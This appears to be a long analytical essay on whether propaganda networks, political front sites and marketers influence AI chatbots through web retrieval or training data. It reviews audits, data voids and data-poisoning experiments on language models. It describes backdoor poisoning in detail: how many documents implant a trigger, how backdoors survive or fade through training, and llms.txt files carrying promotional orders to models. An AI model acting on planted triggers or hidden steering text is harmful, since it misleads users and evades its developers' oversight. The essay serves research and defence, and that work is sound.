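The best-known finding about Pravda concerns chatbots with web search. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), presented this as a finding about training. NewsGuard's own wording adds to the confusion, since it refers to "retrieved data" at the start and to saturating training data later. But some of the claims were only weeks old and seven of the chatbots linked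 to Pravda articles, which suggests that the chatbots retrieved the claims from the web. The audit included no test that could detect an effect on the models' weights.

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit in April 2025 and got a much lower figure.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10, with results combined | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
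| Questions | 15 false claims, each in 3 styles | 13 yes-or-no questions, each put to every chatbot 8 times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers with links to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The chatbots in the two audits linked to Pravda at fairly similar rates, but their rates of repeating false claims differed more than sixfold. They may therefore have found Pravda pages about equally often. Much of the gap in repeating false claims probably comes from how the researchers phrased their questions and scored the answers.

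NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. For example, it asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, no chatbot linked to Pravda.

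In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) found that chatbots produced propaganda several times as often when told to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, as when asked neutral questions. Leading questions did not raise the rate. If the chatbots NewsGuard tested behaved similarly, the prompts designed to produce misinformation account for a large part of the 33%, but this can't be checked from NewsGuard's published totals because they combine all three prompt styles.

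The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Three of their questions were about widely debunked stories, which are easier to get right. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been online for more than six weeks when they ran their test, so a chatbot that searched for those claims may have found a rebuttal that did not exist when NewsGuard ran its own.

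The later audit also has weaknesses. Most of its 416 answers came from asking the same few questions repeatedly, and all 34 answers with Pravda links came from five question-chatbot pairs. Copilot gave 28 of these answers. Only four of the 34 used Pravda to support a false claim, but another ten presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the network more credit than it deserves.

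A larger study favours the lower figure. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated audit, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. This was true for questions about specific Kremlin narratives, and even more so for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used few questions.

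### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which few reliable sources exist, so a few pages can dominate search results. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that use them. If a Russian website invents a battle in a small village, newspapers are unlikely to report that the battle did not happen, so a chatbot that looks up the village will probably find only the false story.

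Alyukov and colleagues think voids explain their results better than grooming. Links to Pravda appeared only when the researchers asked about narrow claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

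This is good evidence about when chatbots retrieve Pravda pages, but weak evidence about training. A link shows what a search found, and a model that learned Pravda's claims in training could repeat them without a link. Data voids also don't rule out manipulation. A network that translates nearly everything pro-Kremlin outlets publish will fill many voids, whether or not anyone targeted them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids deliberately, but they would expect it to focus on obscure topics, which Pravda does not do.

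Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief published in October, reports a more recent test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The test used only data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. On contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

The questions behind those rates were chosen because good sources were missing, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet Russian propaganda. They also include answers that reported a claim and cast doubt on it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the question eight times; some of its answers presented the capture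 as fact, and at least one said there was no evidence for it. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. Both models faced the same lack of good sources, so that lack alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026 and the Mistral answers refer to August, so the models almost certainly got it from a search. DFRLab contrasts retrieval, where blocking the sources might seem an easy remedy, with training. The Global Disinformation Index tested blocking by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that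 blocking has no effect, but the result is consistent with NewsGuard's point that the Pravda network copies its claims from other sites, which remain available after a developer blocks the copies.

The language of a question also affects which sources a chatbot finds. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (*LLM grooming, measured*, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. Latvian had the lowest rate even though it has far less text online than Russian or English, so a small language is not necessarily exposed if independent outlets cover the topic in it.

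Data voids may also matter for training, but not necessarily in the same way. When a search engine returns the only page about a village, a chatbot can quote it. During training, that page is one among billions, and the model may learn nothing lasting from it even though no other page contradicts it.

Tests of models adapted for particular languages give some indirect evidence about training. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open-weight models and found that, when tested in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, while one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. The paper concludes that the composition of the corpus, the languages it covers and the format of the prompt matter more than a model's nominal cultural origin.

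## Many separate campaigns aimed at chatbots in 2026

The Pravda network is one operator with a huge number of pages. Aggregate drift would take many operators, and in 2026 reporters found several kinds: one man with an election guide, an unknown party promoting mostly Democratic candidates, advertising firms working for Israel, and Reddit users who want AI models to absorb nonsense. Companies also write for chatbots, to sell things. There is no sign that these actors coordinate, and some want opposite results.

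### Who is behind the pages

Ben Torres Ezrick controls the Ballot Brief, an AI-built reference site about the US midterm elections. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, treats it as an example of a growing number of websites written for chatbots to read. Werdmuller describes Ezrick as right-wing, but we can't tell from that alone how far the site's guides lean.

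On 30 October, four days before the vote, NPR described a network of 37 websites promoting candidates for federal, state and local office, most of them Democrats. The security firm VisionHeight found the sites, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises the findings. Ten of the sites pose as local news outlets, and each of those promotes one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for instance, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a candidate in Michigan. Someone set up all 37 sites on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. Nobody has publicly identified the network's operator. The Democrats' House campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement.

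The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers. VisionHeight suspects that the operator used AI to write some of the articles, because they appeared in large batches.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank. In August, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reported that, according to a small notice at the foot of the institute's website, the advertising firm Piro created it for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. Piro has received $900,000 from Israel. The institute published 124 reports in nine days (Wullman, *124 reports in nine days*, 2026). The Pravda network would publish that many articles in about twenty minutes at its projected rate.

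The reports carry footnotes but no authors' names, and many open with a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as what caused the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 of them with GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged them all, 11 with high confidence. The tone is neutral, and some reports contradict the Israeli government. One finds little support for a theory Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted, that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents. A filter for slogans would probably catch very little of this. Any slant lies more in the institute's choice of questions and in its answers, which often end up on the subject of rising antisemitism.

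Israel has a much larger contract, worth $46.5 million, with Clock Tower X, the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. The contract calls for "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an investigation by the news site Drop Site. The firm has posted hundreds of articles on sites that mostly get a few hundred visitors a month. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team built nine websites and simulated which content AI platforms were most likely to show.

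Both Israeli efforts are public in that the contractors file papers under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law covering people who work for foreign governments. Few people who ask a chatbot about Gaza will read those filings, however. The Justice Department received a copy of the Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) on 7 August. In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale confirmed the campaign's aim and said that his filings disclose all of it.

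Some actors don't care which side an answer favours. On Reddit, users of the forum r/poisonai make up stories in the hope that AI models will absorb them. One popular story is that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In June, users of DuckDuckGo's AI search got the false answer that Vance had infected President Trump and that both men were dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames partly the forum and partly the software, which combined several sources and made false connections between them. An actor's text can therefore change an answer in a direction the actor did not choose.

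### How often chatbots cited them

Three news organisations tested whether chatbots cite these sites. Werdmuller quotes the Washington Post's results for the Ballot Brief, and Madhyamam's *Israel-linked campaign reportedly targets AI narratives on Gaza* reports Politico's results for the Hanover Institute.

| Campaign | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot Brief | The Washington Post asked about the election | Copilot cited it in 75% of answers and ChatGPT in 22%; Claude linked to it frequently in a second round of tests |
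| Network of 37 sites | NPR asked 37 questions, once each, on 22 and 23 October | ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers (51%), Gemini in none |
| Hanover Institute | Politico asked about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT and Perplexity both cited its reports |

The percentages can't be used to rank the campaigns, because some of NPR's questions were about races in which the network had a whole site for one candidate, and few other pages may have competed for the citation. When NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the network's Wolverine State Report every time. Local politics has many data voids, and a publisher doesn't need many pages to fill one.

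The results depended at least as much on the chatbot as on the campaign. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits and only later began linking to the Ballot Brief. Gemini never cited the network that ChatGPT cited in half its answers, but it also declined to answer seven of the questions. Google may already have acted by then. In early October, VisionHeight had seen one of the sites on the first page of Google's results, above the long-running election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, and Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". A search company can undo this kind of influence in weeks, but a model trained on the pages would keep what it had learned from them until someone retrained it.

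A citation is also a poor measure of how much an answer changed. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first, described his published plan as the most detailed, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR later ran a query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon in all five answers, but only some still described McCann's plan as the most detailed. None of the three tests compared a chatbot's answers with those it would have given if the sites had not existed.

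### Companies do the same for their products

Piro sells companies the same service it provides to Israel. Its website offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg has advertised on LinkedIn that the firm spent months working out how chatbots build their answers about a type of product. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO, after search engine optimisation. A mattress company, for example, writes its pages, or gets other sites to mention it, so that a chatbot asked for a good mattress will recommend its brand.

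Even sellers of this service struggle to measure its effect. The trade publication Digiday reports that *Time* magazine has no consistent measure of visibility across chatbots, so it shows clients how often AI crawlers visit its site. *Time* gets more of these visits than almost all of the nearly 7,000 publisher sites in one monitoring network. A crawler's visit shows that software fetched a page, but not that a chatbot used the page in an answer, let alone that a model trained on it.

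Some marketers now try to get their pages into training data. *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (Mohanadasan, 2026) warns site owners that the company delivering their pages may be blocking Common Crawl's crawler without telling them, which would keep the pages out of the archive "that trains most models". These marketers are trying to influence future models, while most of the political campaigns appear to want citations, which they can check within days.

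Common Crawl has measured one small part of this activity. Many websites, including all 37 in the network that NPR described, now carry an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to the site for language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them. A keyword search found 3,793 with mild steering, such as advice on which pages to focus on, and 102 with promotional orders, such as to always recommend the company's product or never mention competitors, together about 0.7% of the files. The true number is higher because a keyword search misses unexpected phrasings.

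The analysis also shows how publishers who look independent can share a source. Software templates produced about 68% of the files, and the website builder Wix alone accounts for 41%. Hundreds of thousands of site owners therefore publish wording that a handful of companies chose and that the owners probably haven't read. Deduplication should remove much of this repetition. The files may also have little effect on chatbots, since an earlier study cited by Common Crawl found that 97% of such files never received a request.

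### From a citation to a change in the weights

All three tests measured retrieval. Researchers have not followed any of these campaigns' pages through crawling, filtering and training to see whether they change a model's answers with search turned off.

Responsible Statecraft reports that, according to Drop Site's investigation, several chatbots, Copilot and Gemini in particular, "had been successfully trained on" data from Parscale's websites. But the article does not explain how the investigators distinguished training from web search, which both products can use. Finding the pages in a training dataset would be good evidence that a model could have learned from them, but not that its opinions changed.

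These campaigns produce tiny amounts of text relative to the size of a web crawl. If Common Crawl's November archive held all 124 of the Hanover Institute's early reports, they would make up about one page in 18 million. The Pravda network had about 300 times as many pages in the archive by late 2025. Crawlers may also miss election sites, because their operators have little reason to keep them online after the vote.

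On the other hand, the pages that do get crawled may survive filtering better than Pravda's clumsy translations. Olmo 3's quality classifier probably favours clear explainers, and a footnoted answer to a common question looks much like one. Pages written to be cited may therefore also be more likely to pass a training filter, though nobody has run these pages through one to check. Their disclosures are less likely to survive, because programs that extract the main text of a web page often discard the footer, where the Hanover Institute names its sponsor. A model could then train on the argument without the disclosure that would help it discount the source.

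Claims that chatbots retrieve may also enter later training data indirectly. Common Crawl found 287 llms.txt files containing the citation markers that ChatGPT leaves when someone copies its answer out of the browser. People evidently paste chatbot answers into public web pages, which the archive then collects. If an answer repeats a claim from the Ballot Brief, the claim could enter a corpus under another site's name. The markers don't show how much campaign material spreads this way.

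### Where opposed campaigns might cancel

These actors push in opposite directions, and in the additive model such pushes mostly cancel. The network of 37 sites mostly promotes Democrats. One Nation, a conservative group, runs at least six sites with names like Iowa Voice and Ohio Pulse in states with important Senate races, according to News From The States, and has spent roughly $200,000 to $275,000 promoting them on Meta's platforms. Those advertisements are aimed at people, and there is no evidence that One Nation had chatbots in mind, but crawlers can collect the sites regardless of their intended audience.

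However, opposing campaigns cancel out only when they write about the same thing. Sixteen stories praising McCann and a site praising a Republican in Iowa might not change how a model describes the parties overall, but might still shift its answers about each candidate. An opponent is less likely to have written about a smaller subject.

A campaign can also reduce an existing bias. According to Axios, Parscale believed that AI platforms drew mostly on anti-Israel information, and his project was meant to counter it. His pages would move a model toward the middle if he was right, but away from it if he was wrong. Counting the pages doesn't show which would happen, because the direction depends on everything else in the training data.

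Actors who disagree may still push a model the same way on some questions, though this is an inference that no experiment has tested. Rival mattress companies' claims about which brand is best cancel out, but nearly all of their pages imply that a bad night's sleep is a reason to buy a mattress. A model trained on enough of these pages might favour no brand and still recommend buying a mattress too readily. The political campaigns also share habits. AI appears to have written much of their text, and the Hanover Institute and the network of 37 sites both favour a question followed by a confident answer. Such pages, whether left-wing or right-wing, would push a model towards the same picture of what a trustworthy source looks like, even while pulling its politics in opposite directions.

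Differences in which sites allow crawling could add to such a lean. Independent outlets opt out, while anyone paid to influence chatbots has good reason to allow it. Sponsored text could then make up a growing share of the text available for training, even if the sponsors agreed on nothing.

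## The 250-document experiments on poisoning and dataset size

To support its warning about the Pravda network, DFRLab cited an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If 250 documents could also change a model's opinion, whatever the size of the corpus, the Hanover Institute would have had half the documents it needed after nine days, and Common Crawl would contain 160 times as many Pravda pages as necessary. Whether 250 documents would be enough to change an opinion depends on why the number needed for a backdoor stayed constant as the dataset grew.

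### From percentages to counts

For years, researchers measured poisoning as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that for $60 they could have taken over 0.01% of the images in either of two large public collections, by buying expired web domains that the collections still pointed to. They also estimated that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in the copies developers download, even if volunteers soon reverted the edits. These shares were alarming because earlier attacks on image models had often needed only 0.01% of the data.

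Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, then pretrained language models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and put them through post-training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The exception was a backdoor meant to switch off safety training. One of the three had no trigger and made models favour one product over another, or prefer the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California. This attack is much closer to drift than any backdoor, but the team tested it only at 0.1%. They tried lower shares only with their most potent backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%.

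All these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and the results can't show whether the share or the number of tokens mattered. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. That is close to the Pravda network's projected output for a year. If the share is what matters, growing corpora protect a model from any publisher whose output grows more slowly.

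Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the original Olmo corpus and an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned. Together those figures give nearly 0.3% of the corpus. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so the same calculation now gives less than 0.003%.

### 72 models and 250 documents

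Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by fixing the number while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be compute-efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, training 72 models from scratch in total.

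The backdoor was a crude one, meant to make the model produce meaningless text when a rare phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise. The team measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the output, and treated a rise of 50 as visible breakdown. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

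The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Dividing by the size of each corpus gives their share:

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
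| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues give figures of 0.0035% and 0.00016% for the poisoned share of the training data, and both are correct. From the first row of the table to the last, that share falls by a factor of 43, but the result changes little.

The 250 documents in these experiments were already in the training data, and an attacker would have to plant many more on the open web for 250 to get there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of crawled web pages and ran the pages through filters like those of Olmo 3. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, and few of those passed every filter. Overall, planting text succeeded on about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents through.

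### Why more clean text did not help

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. But that can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of data made little difference even when model size stayed the same. The 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were each about as vulnerable on half the usual data as on double.

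A likelier reason is that practically no clean document contains the trigger, so adding more clean text gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. Training on that text may still slowly weaken the association between the trigger and the backdoor behavior.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean text can even make a backdoor stronger. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from text that a copy of itself wrote. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

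In the original 5,000 lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link the German to either. The ordinary lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

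As N grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/P), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found this pattern. The formula simplifies fine-tuning results, and nobody has tested it in pretraining, but it shows one way a constant count could arise.

It also gives a reason to doubt that opinions work the same way. Clarke and colleagues repeated nine versions of the German experiment without names in the training examples, and the effect disappeared in all nine, including versions in which it had exceeded 90%. Without a name as a trigger to tell the two kinds of list apart, the clean lists contradict the poisoned ones. The same may be true of ordinary opinions, which also have no trigger.

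### Density, order and fading

To test whether other features of the data mattered, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples.

The density of poisoned examples in each batch had a small effect. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of training examples, and when many poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The team suspects that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of adjustments, however many poisoned examples contribute to each. In a large, well-shuffled corpus, a few hundred poisoned documents would rarely share a batch.

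The timing of the poisoning during pretraining made little difference. The team started from versions of Pythia that were a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining. At the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment), all three learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, so earlier training on clean text did not protect them.

Later training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Backdoors that all began at almost 100% success faded differently, but the researchers draw no rule from only three cases. When they put the poison at the start of fine-tuning instead, 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. An actor who publishes once may therefore have less lasting influence than one whose text keeps appearing throughout training, though no one has tested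 this with opinions.

### Fine-tuning and the 2026 replications

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor, and they found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The language-switching backdoor required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at all three dataset sizes. The formula they fitted to those results implies that a hundred times more data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth.

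For every poisoned example in the Llama experiment, the team included one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. All the other clean examples were harmless instructions. As the dataset grew, the poisoned examples became a smaller share of it, but their ratio to the most relevant counterexamples stayed at one to one. This matters for drift because the experiment shows that adding unrelated text does not protect a model, but it did not test the effect of adding more opposing text on the same question.

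*SilentCall* (2026) repeats the comparison with a backdoor in models that operate software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The success rate showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, far less than in the earlier study.

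| Experiment | Poisoned examples needed | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | More than 100, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B fine-tuning | About 500 | 100,000 clean examples |

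The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may stay nearly constant as the dataset grows and still differ more than tenfold between behaviours, models or training methods, so 250 is not a universal number. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, changing the learning rate alone moved the number needed from 20 to 90.

### What the experiments left out

The biggest omission is realistic post-training. Souly and colleagues measured the pretraining backdoors in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. In a smaller test, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost vanished. But that training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what was planted may not train against it.

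Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then turned them into software agents with a full sequence of clean post-training. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, a backdoor that triggered a harmful action survived post-training and was stronger in larger models. But with 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model responded to only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that implanting a more complex behaviour, or one that has to survive post-training, can take far more than 250 documents. The study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data, because all its models trained on 100 billion tokens.

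It is also unknown whether the result holds for larger models or longer training. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and developers now train small models on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues took as standard. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, for example, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 840 per parameter. A backdoor could fade over the additional clean training, although the poison would normally be spread through the longer run as well. Finally, each model faced a single attacker, whereas drift involves many sources of influence.

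### Why an opinion may be different

Suppose that one document in 10,000 discusses a certain company and documents average 1,000 tokens. A corpus of 12 billion tokens then contains 1,200 documents about the company, and one of 260 billion contains 26,000. If 250 favourable documents are added, they make up 17% of the company's coverage in the smaller corpus but only 1% in the larger. If the 250 documents instead contained a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else, they would make up 100% of the text containing that phrase in both corpora.

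Both cases could therefore be explained by a single rule, that a model's answer depends on a message's share of the text relevant to the question. For a backdoor, that share is always close to 100%, so the model only needs enough examples to learn from, and the number required looks constant. For an opinion on a common topic, the relevant text grows with the corpus, so a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share and matters less. This hypothesis fits most of the evidence so far.

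It also implies that some topics behave more like triggers than others. A local candidate or a small village may have few pages on the whole web, and a larger crawl may not find many more. In such a data void, a few hundred documents could plausibly be enough to influence a model of any size. Poisoning failed with 100 documents, which suggests that a handful would usually be too few, even with no competing documents. However, a fact may be easier to learn than a strange response to a meaningless phrase.

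In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) provide the best evidence that competing text matters. They continued pretraining models with up to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied how many of the statements were false.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% when 50% were false, and above 55% when 90% or more were false. The training schedule implies that the models in the 50% condition were trained on about 460 false statements per fact, well over 250, yet they gave the false answer less than a third of the time. They were also trained on about as many true statements, and had presumably learned most of the facts before the experiment began.

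The experiment is a limited guide to drift for two reasons. The total amount of text was fixed, so raising the share of false statements also raised their number, and the two effects can't be separated. The training text also contained only these facts, so the results don't show what happens when such facts are a tiny part of a web corpus. Individual answers tended to flip suddenly, which suggests thresholds.

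Graf and colleagues used a setup closer to a real corpus. They planted preferences without triggers, such as for Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so when poisoned text made up the same share of the data, the largest model trained on 20 times as much of it as the smallest. Yet preferences shifted by roughly the same amount at every size, whereas the largest model should have shifted most if only the amount of poisoned text mattered.

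That result fits a rule based on share, but the effect may also have reached its limit. The shift was most stable at the higher shares, where even the smallest model may have been trained on so much poisoned text that more would have made no difference. A test with a fixed amount of text would distinguish between the two explanations.

After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in these preferences and the larger ones less than 15%, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models even after post-training. The two teams used different training recipes, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is another reason not to estimate how well an opinion survives later training from how well a backdoor does.

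### Other measurements of dose and response

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning in the stage of post-training where a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. In experiments from 2024, they altered some of the preferred answers, for instance to mention Tesla or Donald Trump. The effect grew gradually with the poisoned share, and the relation was log-linear, meaning that the results fall on a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale. They found no sign of a fixed number of examples beyond which the share stopped mattering.

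This contradicts Souly and colleagues less directly than it seems to. When the dataset size is fixed, raising the poisoned share also raises the number of poisoned examples, so the same curve could describe either. The attacks also used a trigger, so they planted backdoors rather than opinions. The study does give a reason not to apply any single curve to all models. With 3% of the data poisoned, the average increase in mentions of the chosen subjects ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 80 across 22 models, with no consistent advantage for larger ones.

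A different kind of damage, worse prediction of clean text, also depends on the share of the data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and found that this damage grew as a power of the corrupted share. In the simplest theory, a small share ε moves a model's weights in proportion to ε and worsens its predictions in proportion to ε². By the same reasoning, an opinion score that depends smoothly on the weights should move in proportion to ε.

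That would match the earlier assumption that a publisher's influence is proportional to its share of the corpus. But the measured powers were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length, so the simplest theory fails even for general quality. Proportional drift is a reasonable starting assumption, but it still needs to be tested.

### An experiment that would settle it

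A researcher could separately vary the number of documents that express an opinion, the amount of other text on the same topic, and the amount of unrelated text. The three candidate rules predict different effects for a fixed number of opinion documents.

| What decides the shift | After adding unrelated text | After adding other text on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of opinion documents | Same shift | Same shift |
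| Their share of the whole corpus | Smaller shift | Almost the same shift |
| Their share of text on the topic | Same shift | Smaller shift |

Adding text on a narrow topic would barely enlarge the corpus, so it is easy to tell the second rule from the third. For example, doubling the coverage of one company would roughly halve the opinion's share of that coverage but leave its share of the corpus almost unchanged.

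The added text would have to be balanced, or it would shift the model's opinion by itself. Each model would also need a matching model trained without the opinion documents, and the training would have to be repeated with several random seeds, because a shift of one or two points could otherwise be chance. The researcher would ask ordinary questions with no trigger about a familiar company and an invented one, both before and after post-training. The invented company would start with no competing text, so its results should resemble a backdoor's if competing text makes the difference.

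Graf and colleagues already trained models of five sizes with planted preferences, and models of those sizes would be large enough for a first version of the experiment. The main addition would be a series in which the number of planted documents stays fixed while the corpus grows.

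## When a small share of the corpus teaches a model nothing

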